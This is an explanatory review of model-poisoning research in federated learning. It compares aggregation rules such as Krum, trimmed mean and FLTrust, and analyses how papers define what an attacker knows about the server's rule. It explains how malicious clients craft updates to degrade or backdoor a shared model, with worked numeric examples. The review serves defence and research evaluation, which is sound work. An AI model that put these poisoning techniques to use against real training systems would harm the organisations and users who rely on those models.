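# Attacker knowledge in federated-learning poisoning research: AGR-agnostic and aggregation-aware threat models

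## Federated learning, aggregation rules and poisoning

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners. Each participant, or client, trains the model on its own data and sends back only the resulting change to the model. A central server combines the changes, sends out the improved model and repeats the process. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the method at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had mobile phones in mind, because phones hold photographs and typed messages that are useful for training but that people have reason not to upload. Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) report in *Decoding FL Defenses* that Google has since adopted the method for next-word prediction in its Gboard keyboard, Apple for speech recognition in Siri, and the Chinese bank WeBank for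 predicting credit risk.

Because the server never sees the clients' data, it cannot check how a client arrived at its update, and a malicious client can send any numbers it likes. The harm depends on the aggregation rule (AGR), the function the server uses to combine the clients' updates into one change to the shared model. Researchers call this sabotage poisoning, and they have devised many attacks and many aggregation rules meant to withstand them. A paper's threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and can do, and papers differ on whether the attacker knows the server's aggregation rule.

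### One round of training

The server stores the shared model, called the global model, as a long list of numbers called parameters. At the start of each round, it picks a set of clients (at random in McMahan and colleagues' design) and sends them the current parameters. Each chosen client adjusts the parameters on its own data alone, using stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of taking small steps that reduce the model's error on a batch of examples. It then sends the result back. The server applies its aggregation rule to the results it has received, updates the global model and begins the next round.

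What a client returns depends on the training scheme. In FedSGD, the simpler scheme, it computes and returns one gradient, which is used to adjust the parameters to reduce the error. In federated averaging (FedAvg), it makes several passes over its data, then returns its new parameters or the difference between them and the ones it received. FedAvg requires more computation on each device but less communication. McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds with it than with synchronised gradient descent. Papers on poisoning therefore refer to gradients, local models or updates. For the rules that Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) study in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, sending a local model is equivalent to sending a gradient, so "update" can cover all of these.

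Honest updates differ from one another, often by a lot, because one person's phone is not representative of the population and heavy users hold far more data than light ones. FedAvg accounts for the difference in data volume by weighting each client by its share of the training examples. The differences in the data itself remain, so any rule that tries to pick out a dishonest update has to distinguish it from the natural variation among honest ones.

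In cross-silo federated learning, the clients are tens to a few hundred organisations, such as banks or hospitals, and all of them take part in every round. In cross-device federated learning, the clients are phones, watches and other small devices, numbering from a few thousand to billions, and the server samples only a tiny fraction of them each round. The number of malicious clients in a round therefore varies in a cross-device system, while in a cross-silo system it stays the same. *Manipulating the Byzantine* (Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2021) simulates the cross-device case with 3,400 clients, of which 60 take part in each round. If a fifth of all the clients were malicious, a round would include twelve of them on average.

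### Kinds of poisoning

McMahan and colleagues listed clients that send corrupted updates as a practical problem for deployed systems, but left it outside the scope of their paper. Later researchers classify deliberate corruption by what the attacker can manipulate and wants to achieve.

In data poisoning, the attacker changes the training examples on the malicious clients, for instance by swapping their labels, and the clients then compute their updates as usual. In model poisoning, the attacker writes the update directly. Model poisoning is at least as powerful because the attacker can send any update that data poisoning would produce, and most of the updates they might choose would be hard to produce by changing examples. Fang and colleagues found that data poisoning had limited success against aggregation rules designed to resist attack. Most work on such rules has therefore concentrated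 on model poisoning, although it also requires the attacker to control what the client sends, not just the data it learns from.

An untargeted attack aims to make the model worse on every input. Fang and colleagues give the example of a firm that wants to make a competitor's system unusable. A targeted attack aims to change the model's output on particular inputs while leaving the rest unaffected. The best-known targeted attacks are backdoor attacks, in which the model behaves normally until an input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker, such as a small pattern in an image, and then gives the answer the attacker wants. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr regard untargeted attacks as the more severe threat because they can cripple the model entirely. That ranking is debatable, since a crippled model is easier to notice than a backdoor designed to leave ordinary accuracy intact.

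Untargeted attacks are usually measured by attack impact, which is the global model's accuracy without the attack minus its accuracy with it, in percentage points. If a model would have reached 80% accuracy but reaches 55% under attack, the impact is 25 points. Impact has a ceiling, because an attack that reduces a model to random guessing can lower accuracy little further. With ten equally common classes, guessing yields 10%, so the model in the example could lose about 70 points. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also use the highest accuracy the global model reaches at any point in training, which assumes the server keeps the best version. An attack that ruins a model late in training, after a good version already exists, therefore scores low.

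### Rules for combining updates

The term "Byzantine" in research on resisting such attacks comes from distributed computing, where it describes a component that may behave in any way, through fault or malice. Below, *n* is the number of clients in a round and *f* is the largest number of them that the server expects to be malicious.

The standard aggregation rule is the mean of the clients' updates, with or without FedAvg's weights. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that one malicious client can control its output. To make the unweighted mean of *n* updates equal any chosen vector U, the client sends *n*U minus the sum of the other updates. The same method works for any fixed weighted sum in which no weight is zero. The proof assumes that the client knows the other updates, but an attacker who cannot see them can still corrupt the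 mean by sending a very large update.

For each parameter, the coordinate-wise median takes the middle of the *n* values that the clients sent, or the mean of the middle two if *n* is even. As long as malicious clients are in the minority, the result lies within the range of the honest values. The trimmed mean also works parameter by parameter, discarding the largest and smallest values and averaging the rest. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) gives the standard definitions of both rules and uses β for the fraction removed at each end. Fang and colleagues, like Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, use β for the number removed. If *f* clients are malicious, the server has to remove at least *f* values at each end to be sure that no extreme malicious value survives, so it needs some idea of how many attackers to expect.

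Yin and colleagues proved that for strongly convex problems (roughly, those whose error surface is a single bowl) the trimmed mean's error shrinks as fast as any method's can. If a fraction α of the *n* clients is malicious and each client holds *s* examples, the error is of the order α/√*s* + 1/√(*sn*). The first term comes from the malicious clients, and adding more clients reduces it only if the malicious share falls. The second is ordinary statistical error, which falls as more clients join. Fang and colleagues object that such results leave out constant factors, so a rule with a hundred times the error can have the same rate.

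Blanchard and colleagues' Krum rule compares whole updates. It scores each update by summing its squared distances to the *n* − *f* − 2 nearest other updates. The server adopts the single update with the lowest score, breaking ties by the smallest client identifier. Krum uses only near neighbours because two colluding clients can defeat the more obvious rule of choosing the update closest to all the others. One client sends a distant vector that drags the overall average towards it, and the other sends exactly that displaced average, which the rule then selects. Krum prevents this by leaving the distant vector out of the other updates' scores. Its guarantee holds when *n* is greater than 2*f* + 2 and the honest updates do not scatter too widely.

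Krum keeps only one update, which slows learning. Multi-Krum averages several, and the name refers to two procedures. Blanchard and colleagues select one update by Krum, remove it, and repeat on the remainder until they have *m* updates, with *n* − *m* greater than 2*f* + 2. They also mention a faster version, which computes the scores once and averages the *m* updates with the lowest scores, but they did not prove it robust. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) define this second version in *Byzantine Machine Learning* and prove it robust for any *m* up to *n* − *f*. With ten clients, of whom two may be malicious, the original condition allows averaging at most three updates, and the newer one allows up to eight.

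Bareilles and colleagues measure a rule's robustness by the squared distance between its output and the average of the honest updates, divided by the variance of the honest updates. They take the largest value this ratio can reach over all possible inputs, so a smaller value means a more robust rule. For ten clients and two attackers, their formulas show that no rule can get below 1/3. Krum's value lies between 1 and about 7.8, and that of Multi-Krum with *m* = 8 lies between 1.3 and about 4.4. Because these ranges overlap, the proofs don't establish which rule is safer in the worst case at this size, and practitioners' preference for Multi-Krum is based on experiments.

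Four other rules recur in the literature:

- Bulyan, from *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018), selects a set of updates by repeated use of Krum and then, for each parameter, averages the selected values nearest the median; its guarantee needs *n* to be at least 4*f* + 3, which ten clients with two attackers miss by one.
- Adaptive federated averaging (AFA), which Muñoz-González, Co and Lupu (2019) propose in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning through Adaptive Model Averaging*, drops updates whose cosine similarity to the weighted average (a measure of how closely two vectors point the same way) is out of line with the others', and gives less weight to clients with a poor record before blocking them altogether.
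- Norm clipping, tested as a defence against backdoors in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019), shrinks every update longer than a threshold M to length M and leaves shorter ones as they are.
- *FLTrust* (2020) describes a server that collects a small clean dataset of its own, computes an update from it and trusts each client according to how closely the client's update resembles that one.

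### Ten clients and one parameter

A model with one parameter is enough to show how the main rules behave. Suppose ten clients take part in a round and two are malicious, the 20% share that Khan and colleagues describe as a common benchmark. The eight honest clients send 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.2, which average 1.0.

In the baseline case, the other two clients are honest and also send 1.0. The ten values sum to 10, so the mean is 1.0. The median is also 1.0, because the fifth and sixth values in order of size are both 1.0. The trimmed mean drops the two lowest values (0.8 and one 0.9) and the two highest (one 1.1 and 1.2), and the remaining six average 1.0.

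Krum scores each value by the sum of squared distances to its six nearest neighbours. For a client that sent 1.0, three of these neighbours are at the same value and three are 0.1 away, so its score is 3 × 0.01 = 0.03. The clients at 0.9 and 1.1 score 0.05, and those at 0.8 and 1.2 score 0.18. Krum returns the value with the lowest score, 1.0. The newer form of Multi-Krum with *m* = 8 leaves out only the two extreme values and averages the rest, which also gives 1.0.

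The choice of rule therefore makes no difference here when every client is honest, but it matters once the two malicious clients send something else. The eight honest values have a variance of 0.015. At that variance, the upper bounds of Bareilles and colleagues limit Krum's output to within about 0.34 of the honest average and Multi-Krum's to within about 0.26, whatever the attackers send and however much they know. The mean has no such limit. The bounds don't determine how far a particular attacker will move the output, or how an error of 0.2 in each of many rounds would affect a real model's accuracy.

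An attack's success depends partly on how well it fits the aggregation rule. Shome and Eiers (2026), in *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning*, point out that existing defences make different assumptions about what a malicious update looks like: an abnormal value in one coordinate, a position away from the cluster of honest updates, or an unusual direction or history. An update can therefore pass one test and fail another. For example, norm clipping leaves an update of ordinary length unchanged even if it points the wrong way, but FLTrust would give that update little or no weight.

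Blanchard and colleagues assume that attackers know everything about the system, including the aggregation rule. A real client receives the global model but may not learn how the server produced it. If the two malicious clients in the example know which rule the server runs, they might calculate their numbers for that rule. Otherwise, they might look for numbers that would get past any rule the server is likely to use.

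## What it means to know the aggregation rule

An attack is AGR-agnostic if it computes the malicious updates without using the server's actual aggregation rule. It may use the global model, the malicious clients' own data and any honest updates the attacker can see. If the server's rule changes while these inputs stay fixed for a single round, the malicious updates stay the same. Over many rounds they will still vary with the rule, because the rule affects the global model that the attack starts from.

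An attacker who knows the aggregation rule can use its output to design the attack. Let *g* be the rule's output when every client is honest and *g*′ its output under attack. Fang and colleagues choose the malicious updates that maximise *s* · (*g* − *g*′), where *s* holds +1 for each parameter that would rise without the attack and −1 for each that would fall. Both *g* and *g*′ are outputs of the rule, so the attacker cannot evaluate the formula without knowing the rule. Min-Max, an AGR-agnostic attack by Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, moves the malicious update as far as possible from the honest average while keeping its distance from every honest update no greater than the largest distance between any two honest updates. The attacker needs only the updates to check that condition.

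The definition describes the attack, not the attacker's knowledge. An aggregation-aware attacker, who is assumed to know the server's rule, can still run an AGR-agnostic attack. This may even be the better choice, since in some of Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's experiments an agnostic attack did more damage than the one they had tailored to the rule.

Papers that propose defences often state what the attacker knows without saying which attacks use that knowledge. *FLTrust* assumes a "full-knowledge" attacker who knows the aggregation rule and every client's data and updates, but only one of the attacks it tests, which it calls adaptive, uses FLTrust's own rule. In label flipping, malicious clients simply train on mislabelled examples. The Scaling attack, a backdoor attack that multiplies the poisoned updates by a large factor, needs only the malicious clients' own data and updates, the loss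 function and the learning rate. Two other attacks are tailored to different aggregation rules.

### The parts of a rule

Blanchard and colleagues treat the aggregation rule as a deterministic function of the vectors the clients send in the current round. An attacker who has that function and the vectors can compute the server's output exactly. The output of many later rules also depends on data the server holds, on random draws or on earlier rounds, and an attacker may know only some of these. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr observe that a platform can conceal the details of its rule, its parameters, or both.

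At minimum, an attacker might know only the family of rule, for example that the server discards updates far from the rest. A better-informed attacker might know the rule's name but not the exact algorithm. Someone who knows that the server runs Multi-Krum, for instance, may not know whether it recomputes the scores after each selection, and the two versions can keep different updates. An attacker might also know the rule's parameters, such as the number of malicious clients that Krum assumes, the number of values that trimmed mean removes, or the threshold length τ above which Centered Clipping shortens an update.

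Private data is harder to obtain than any of these. FLTrust depends on the server's own clean examples, called the root dataset. Fang and colleagues propose two defences that also rely on server data. The server measures how each client's model affects the global model's error or loss on a validation dataset, and drops the clients whose effect is worst. An attacker who knows how such a defence works still cannot calculate which clients it will drop without the validation data or something close to it.

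Some aggregation rules make random choices. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's divide-and-conquer (DnC) defence, for example, picks a random subset of the model's parameters (10,000 in most of their experiments) and removes the updates that stand out most along the direction in which the updates vary most. When they attack DnC, they give the attacker the whole algorithm and all the honest updates but not the random subset, which they think no attacker could know. The attacker can still draw its own subsets and look for an update that usually survives.

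Some rules also depend on past rounds. Adaptive federated averaging weights clients by their past record, so an exact simulation needs the current weights. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr assume that all clients have equal weights. Their attack still does a lot of damage, and they expect it would be stronger with the true weights. FLDetector, another defence, predicts each client's next update from past rounds and removes clients whose updates repeatedly differ from the prediction. Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning*, found this history hard to build into an attack and offer only an agnostic attack on FLDetector.

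### What an attack on trimmed mean or FLTrust needs

Trimmed mean has no private data, randomness or memory, so the attacker needs to know at most the algorithm and β, the number of values removed at each end. In the usual case, the attacker doesn't need β either. Fang and colleagues show that the best attack, which doesn't use β, is for every malicious client to send a value below all the honest ones to push a parameter down, or above them all to push it up.

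The ten-client example from the previous section shows why. The eight honest values run from 0.8 to 1.2. Suppose the two malicious clients both send 0.7. With β = 2, the server drops both malicious values, the 1.2 and one of the two 1.1s, then averages 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 to get 0.95. Setting β to 3 or 4 also gives 0.95, as does taking the median. Sending 0.1 instead of 0.7 would change none of these results.

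Knowing β would help the attackers if the server had set it too low. With β = 1, one of the malicious values survives the trimming, so the attackers should send a very large negative number. Fang and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the server knows how many clients are compromised and sets its parameters accordingly. They assume this to get a lower bound on the threat, because a real server would have to guess the number.

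An attacker needs to know much more to target FLTrust. The server computes its own update, *g*₀, and weights each client's update by its cosine similarity to *g*₀, or by zero if the similarity is negative. It then rescales all the client updates to the length of *g*₀ and takes their weighted average. FLTrust has no trimming number or assumed number of attackers to find out, but even an attacker who knows the whole formula cannot calculate any update's weight without *g*₀.

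The adaptive attack in *FLTrust* therefore takes as input the direction and length of *g*₀, together with every client's update. The attacker does not need the length, because it only scales the quantity that the attack maximises and does not affect which malicious directions are best. The direction is essential, and even a stolen copy of the root dataset would not reproduce it exactly, because the server trains on randomly drawn batches. An attacker without access to the server could estimate the direction by averaging the malicious clients' own honest updates, but would be weaker than the attacker *FLTrust* assumes. "The attacker knows that the server runs FLTrust" could therefore mean that the attacker has read the paper or that it can see the server's internal state every round.

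### Guessing the rule, probing it and knowing everything

An attacker who does not know the rule can choose a surrogate and attack as though the server were running it, as Fang and colleagues do when they assume that the rule is unknown. Read literally, the definition of AGR-agnostic covers this attack, because the calculation does not depend on the server's actual rule. It is clearer to reserve the term for attacks that are not built for any particular rule, because a surrogate attack depends on the attacker's guess. It is identical to the tailored attack if the guess is right, and otherwise its success depends on how similarly the two rules respond to the same updates. Fang and colleagues report that their attacks transfer between rules to varying degrees, whereas Shejwalkar and Houmansadr write that those attacks have no noticeable impact without knowledge of the rule.

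An attacker can also learn about the rule from how the global model changes. Suppose again that the two malicious clients send 0.7, and that they know all eight honest values. If the global model then moves by 0.94, the server is taking the mean. A move of 0.95 points to trimmed mean or the median, and a move of 1.0 points to Krum. Attackers who could only estimate the honest values would have trouble telling 0.94 from 0.95 in one round, although they might manage it over many. An attacker who uses these observations to decide what to send next may learn a good deal about the rule, even after starting with no knowledge of it.

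An attack can use past global models without probing the aggregation rule. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) describes an attack in which each malicious client works alone and uses the sequence of global models only to judge how far it can depart from an honest update. The rule shaped that sequence, so it influences the attack indirectly. But the attack is still AGR-agnostic, because it does not try to identify the rule and, given the same sequence, would send the same update whichever rule the server was running.

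The theory of Byzantine robustness, by contrast, assumes that attackers know the aggregation rule. In Blanchard and colleagues' model, attackers can collaborate and see both the aggregation function and the vectors that the other workers propose. Researchers often call such an attacker omniscient, though it controls at most *f* workers and cannot tamper with the server.

Assuming this kind of omniscience is more a mathematical convenience than a claim about real attackers. The proof for Krum allows the malicious vectors to be anything, including vectors that depend on the honest ones, so it covers whatever an attacker might send. It also covers accidents. *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017), the conference version of the Krum paper, lists software bugs, network delays and biased datasets as causes of failure alongside deliberate attack. Such a guarantee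 does not weaken if the rule becomes public. It applies equally to an attacker who knows nothing, provided that its other conditions hold, such as the limit on how widely the honest updates scatter.

### Hard cases

Min-Max and a related attack, Min-Sum, rely on an assumption about robust rules in general rather than on any particular rule. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr reason that robust rules remove or weaken an update because it is far from the honest ones or has an unusual distribution of values or an unusual length. Both attacks therefore keep the malicious update close to the honest ones. This assumption is general knowledge in the field and requires no information about the server, so the attacks still count as AGR-agnostic.

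An attacker's belief about the aggregation rule can be wrong, which weakens the attack. Plain federated averaging rejects no updates, so an attacker gains nothing by staying close to the honest ones. Mouri and colleagues tested this case on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, with a fifth of the clients malicious. The Min-Max attack lowered accuracy by 17.7 points, while Fang and colleagues' attack, in which the attacker knew the rule, lowered it by 85.2 points.

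Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's choice of direction is harder to classify. Their attacks push the malicious update in one of three fixed directions. In their attack on Multi-Krum with the CIFAR-10 image set, one direction lowered the model's accuracy by 36.8 points, and the other two lowered it by 14.2 and 16.3. An attacker who knows the rule simulates an attack on it and keeps the direction that works best. An attacker who doesn't know the rule picks the direction that does the most damage against the largest number of known rules.

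This second procedure passes the test, because changing the server's rule would not change the direction chosen. But the server's rule may well be among those the attacker used to choose the direction. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr evaluate their agnostic attacks largely on the same rules that they used to choose the direction. Their results are good evidence about an attacker who faces an unidentified rule from the published literature, but weaker evidence about one who faces an unpublished rule.

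Shejwalkar and Houmansadr class Fang and colleagues' attack on trimmed mean as tailored to the server's rule. When the attacker cannot see the honest updates, the attack estimates each parameter's direction and range from updates that the malicious clients compute honestly, then picks values just outside that range. None of these steps simulates trimmed mean, and they would run the same way against any server. The classification is still reasonable, because Fang and colleagues derived the attack from how trimmed mean works, and the attacker chooses it after learning that the server uses trimmed mean or the median. A test of whether an attack uses knowledge of the rule therefore has to cover the choice of attack as well as its calculations. If someone used the same attack against every server without checking which rule it used, trimmed mean would be serving as a surrogate rule.

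Yang and colleagues call one version of their attack on Centered Clipping "AGR-agnostic" because the attacker does not know the threshold τ. The attack still relies on the form of the rule, since it lengthens the malicious update until it reaches a guessed threshold. This attacker is more accurately described as knowing the algorithm and guessing a parameter. For FLDetector and two other defences, the same paper uses "AGR-agnostic" for an attacker who does not know which rule the server has chosen, so the label covers two quite different levels of knowledge.

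The results also show that not knowing a parameter does not always weaken an attack. With 20% malicious clients, a true clipping threshold of 10 and a set of clothing images, the model reached 84% accuracy without an attack. The attack reduced accuracy to 40% when it was computed for the correct threshold, 83% when it used a guess of 0.1, and 10%, which is no better than chance, when it used a guess of 1,000. The likely reason is that the malicious update is an honest update plus a harmful component. A high guess makes the harmful component much larger than the honest one, and clipping then shortens the update without changing its direction. An attacker who knew that the algorithm works this way could guess high and would not need to know the threshold.

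### The same words for different attackers

Labels for the attacker's knowledge vary between papers, and occasionally within one. *XFED* describes Min-Max, Min-Sum and an older attack called LIE ("A little is enough") as aggregation-agnostic in its review of earlier work, but calls the same three "non-aggregation-agnostic" in its account of the experiments. The caption to its main results supports the first description, because it gives only Fang and colleagues' attack access to the rule. The other three have a different advantage over XFED, since they can see the updates of all the compromised clients. The later label is probably a mistake, but a reader who relied on it would conclude that these attacks need the server's rule.

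"Full knowledge" is the least reliable label, because it does not necessarily include knowledge of the aggregation rule. *Find a Scapegoat* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies an attack meant to reveal whether a particular example was in an honest client's training data. Its "full-knowledge" attacker sees every client's update but does not know the aggregation rule. Fang and colleagues use the phrase to mean knowledge of the honest clients' data and models, and treat knowledge of the rule as a separate question.

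| Source | Label | Knows the rule | Sees all honest updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blanchard and colleagues | full knowledge of the system | yes | yes |
| *FLTrust* | full-knowledge setting | yes | yes |
| Fang and colleagues | full knowledge | yes or no | yes |
| Mo and colleagues | full-knowledge attack | no | yes |
| Shejwalkar and Houmansadr | updates-only adversary | no | yes |
| Shejwalkar and Houmansadr | agnostic adversary | no | no |

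As the last two rows show, "agnostic" is narrower than "AGR-agnostic" in Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's usage. Their agnostic adversary knows neither the rule nor the honest updates, but either adversary in those rows can run an AGR-agnostic attack. "Omniscient" can also be misread. *PIRATE* (2019), which proposes a blockchain-based system for distributed learning, discusses an omniscient worker who obtains all the other workers' gradients in time to respond to them. This worker knows the updates but does not necessarily know the rule.

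Several other terms overlap with "AGR-agnostic" but differ in meaning. In machine-learning security, "black-box" usually describes an attacker who can query a model but cannot see its parameters. A federated client receives the parameters whenever it takes part, so the term makes sense here only if it means that the server's rule is hidden. "Blind" does not specify whether the attacker cannot see the rule, the honest updates or both. "Defence-unaware" is broader, because a server can have defences outside its aggregation rule, such as checks on whether a client is a genuine device.

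Mouri and colleagues use "aggregation-targeted" for what Shejwalkar and Houmansadr call "AGR-tailored". The newer term is easily confused with "targeted", which describes attacks aimed at particular inputs. Fang and colleagues' attack, for example, is both aggregation-targeted and untargeted. "Adaptive" is ambiguous too. *FLTrust* uses it for an attack designed against the defence the paper proposes, and Shejwalkar and Houmansadr use it the same way for their own defence, so in both cases the attack is a tailored one. But "adaptive" could also describe an attack that adjusts to feedback from the global model, and such an attack may start with no knowledge of the defence.

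## What else attackers are assumed to know and control

An attacker who does not know the aggregation rule may still be able to read every honest update, or may control a fifth of all the clients. Researchers choose these assumptions separately, so two attacks that do not require knowledge of the rule can need very different resources.

### Knowledge of the rule and of the updates

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr classify attackers by whether they know the aggregation rule and whether they see the benign updates, which are the updates that honest clients send. The combinations give four adversaries:

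| | Sees the benign updates | Does not see them |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the rule | agr-updates | agr-only |
| Does not know the rule | updates-only | agnostic |

The four adversaries are otherwise the same. Each receives the global model in every round, writes the malicious clients' updates directly and controls fewer than half of the clients (20% by default). Shejwalkar and Houmansadr concede that the agr-updates adversary has limited practical significance. They include it to learn how severe an attack could be, and because a service provider can use it to test its own aggregation rule. They include the updates-only adversary to find an upper limit on the damage their AGR-agnostic attacks can do.

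The four adversaries are only partially ordered by strength. The agr-updates adversary is at least as strong as the other three because it can ignore any knowledge it does not need, and the agnostic adversary is no stronger than any of the others. The agr-only and updates-only adversaries cannot be ranked against each other, because each knows something the other does not, and which knowledge is more useful depends on the server's aggregation rule.

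The ten-client example shows both outcomes. The eight honest clients send values from 0.8 to 1.2, and the two malicious clients would each have sent 1.0 if they had trained honestly. Suppose first that the server takes the mean. An agr-only attacker knows this and can have both malicious clients send −1,000,000, which moves the result to about −200,000. An updates-only attacker doesn't know the rule, so it has to allow for one that rejects outliers. If it uses Min-Max, which keeps the malicious value no further from any honest value than the largest distance between two honest values, both clients send 0.8 and the mean moves only from 1.0 to 0.96.

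Now suppose that the server runs Krum. The updates-only attacker again sends 0.8 twice, which crowds the lower end of the range, so Krum selects 0.9 instead of 1.0. The agr-only attacker knows that Krum tends to select values from crowded regions, but it cannot infer the spread of the other values from its own two, which are identical. If it guesses 0.5, Krum still selects 1.0. If it guesses 0.99, Krum selects that malicious value, but the damage is tiny. The updates-only attacker does better here unless the agr-only attacker guesses well.

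### Estimating the honest updates

Attackers who cannot see the benign updates can estimate them if the clients they control hold genuine data. In Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's method, each malicious client trains on its own data as a benign client would, but sends the result to the attacker instead of the server. The attacker then runs the same calculation as an attacker who can see the benign updates, using the average and spread of these results in place of the true benign average and spread.

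If the malicious clients' data resembles everyone else's, the error in the attacker's estimate of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of clients it controls. The honest values in the example have a standard deviation of about 0.12, so two clients would typically miss the average by about 0.09 and twenty clients by about 0.03. The spread is harder to estimate. Min-Max uses the largest distance between any two honest updates, and eighty honest clients form 3,160 pairs, while twenty malicious ones form only 190. The attacker will therefore tend to underestimate the largest distance and attack more cautiously than it needs to.

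Differences between clients' data make the attackers' estimate worse, because the few phones or hospitals they control may not be typical. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr run most of their experiments on data divided evenly at random, because they argue that a model trained on such data is the hardest to poison. But an even division also makes the malicious clients' data a fair sample of the whole, which helps attackers who have to estimate.

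Papers sometimes differ on which updates an attack needs. LIE adds a small amount of noise to the average of some honest updates. According to Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, it assumes the attacker knows all the benign clients' updates. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024) describes it as averaging only the compromised clients' honest updates. The formula works with either set, so researchers who test LIE need to specify which one the attacker had.

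### How many clients an attacker can reach

In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2022) directly criticize the usual assumption that attackers control 20% of clients. Two of the four authors worked at Google, whose Gboard keyboard has about a billion installations. At that scale, the paper notes, an attacker with the 25% share that some attack papers allow would control 250 million Android devices.

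They start by separating threat models according to three choices. The attack is either model poisoning or data poisoning. The attacker either sees the global model or does not, and acts either repeatedly during training or once beforehand. Of the eight combinations, they consider only two practical:

- In model poisoning, the attacker breaks into devices, sees the global model whenever the server selects one of them, and writes new malicious updates throughout training.
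- In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the clients' data once, before training begins, and never sees the global model.

They reject the other six combinations. An attacker who can write updates has already broken into the device and can therefore see the model, which rules out model poisoning without seeing the model. Such an attacker would also have no reason to act only once or to change only data. An attacker who never sees the model has nothing to adapt to, so repeated data poisoning makes little sense.

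The two practical attackers differ in how many clients they can compromise. Shejwalkar and colleagues put the realistic limit at 0.1% of clients for data poisoning, which requires less access, and 0.01% for model poisoning. However, a model poisoner can send updates that no dataset could produce. Their example is a function that returns the larger of two numbers. Its gradient with respect to either number is always 0 or 1, whatever the data, but a model poisoner can report any value.

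These limits come from surveys and discussions with experts, not from measurements of real attacks. The argument for them is mainly about cost. A physical phone costs about $25, and the attacker also has to gain full control of it, evade malware scanners and device integrity checks, and keep the malicious code compatible with an app that changes often. For a keyboard with a billion users, 0.01% is 100,000 phones, or $2.5 million at that price, while 25% would cost more than $6 billion. The attacker could instead rent a botnet (a network of hijacked devices), but might earn more by using it for fraud or ransomware. An insider at the app's developer could more easily control a double-digit percentage of devices, but could probably also control the server, which attack papers assume is honest.

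Both practical attackers know the server's aggregation rule, and against norm clipping the model poisoner also knows the threshold. The paper's optimistic conclusion about real systems therefore depends on the attacker controlling few clients, not on the rule being secret.

### What happens at realistic shares

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested these attackers on simulated systems of 1,000 to 34,000 clients, with 25 to 50 taking part in each round. When the server used a robust rule (norm clipping, Multi-Krum or trimmed mean), attacks with the realistic shares of malicious clients lowered accuracy by at most about one percentage point. With 1% malicious clients, the loss was still below one point in most settings. In a longer test of 5,000 rounds, model poisoning by 0.1% of clients did not affect accuracy under Multi-Krum or trimmed mean, and lowered it by less than five points under norm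 clipping.

They also report that plain averaging "converges with high accuracy", contrary to the common belief that a single malicious client can ruin the model. On the CIFAR-10 image set, data poisoning at 0.1% reduced accuracy from 86.6% to 85.1%, and model poisoning at 0.01% reduced it to 82.9%. On Purchase, a dataset of shopping records, data poisoning had almost no effect, but model poisoning reduced accuracy from 85.4% to 76.4%. The figures for FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, are inconsistent. The introduction gives losses of 2 points for data poisoning and 10 for model poisoning, but the results section gives about 5 and 2.

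The same paper argues that a fall from 85% to between 78% and 82% is significant for a commercial service, because it could give a competitor an advantage and go unnoticed for a long time. By that standard, the attack that caused the nine-point loss on Purchase succeeded.

The result for averaging also depends on how often the server selects a malicious client. If it selects 50 clients per round and 0.01% of all clients are malicious, it selects a malicious one about once every 200 rounds. That client can send an enormous update that stops the model from learning. But attack impact is calculated from the model's best accuracy during training, so the measured impact is still small if the model trained well before that round.

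Larger rounds would remove much of this protection. Shejwalkar and colleagues write that production systems may use up to 5,000 clients in a round. At that size, if the same 0.01% of clients were malicious, about 39% of rounds would include at least one. They acknowledge that selecting more clients strengthens model poisoning against averaging but makes no noticeable difference with the robust rules. Their case for simple robust rules such as norm clipping is therefore much stronger than their case for using no defence.

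For cross-silo systems, they consider model poisoning impractical because the attacker would have to stay hidden inside several banks or hospitals that have contracts with one another and professionally maintained software. They instead tested data poisoning by the organisations' own users, for example with 50 malicious users spread evenly across 50 organisations or all placed in one. These attacks had no effect, even when the server combined updates by averaging.

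Later attack papers mostly respond to this criticism by proposing cheaper ways to control a large share of clients, not by showing that 0.01% is enough. Xie and colleagues agree that compromising many genuine clients costs too much, so they use fake ones. Mouri and colleagues suggest malware that works on each infected device without central control.

### Fake clients

An attacker can take over real participants, called compromised clients, or create fake clients. Xie and colleagues note that a laptop running Android emulators, programs that imitate phones, could simulate many fake clients at once. The attacker fully controls each fake client without having to break into anything.

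Fake clients work only if the service admits them. Researchers disagree about how realistic this threat is, partly because they disagree about which systems to study. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that a production system checks whether its clients are genuine. They argue that if an attacker could operate millions of fake accounts, the provider should fix those checks before deploying federated learning. Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024), in *Fake or Compromised?*, accept this for well-protected applications such as Gboard and Siri, but consider fake clients a realistic threat to applications built on less secure third-party software.

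An attacker with only fake clients usually has no genuine data, so it cannot estimate the honest updates by training on its own clients. It has to rely on the global models the server sends out. MPAF, an attack by Cao and Gong, uses them to push the global model towards a randomly chosen bad one. PoisonedFL, an attack by Xie and colleagues, estimates the size of the honest updates by subtracting its own contribution from the last change in the global model.

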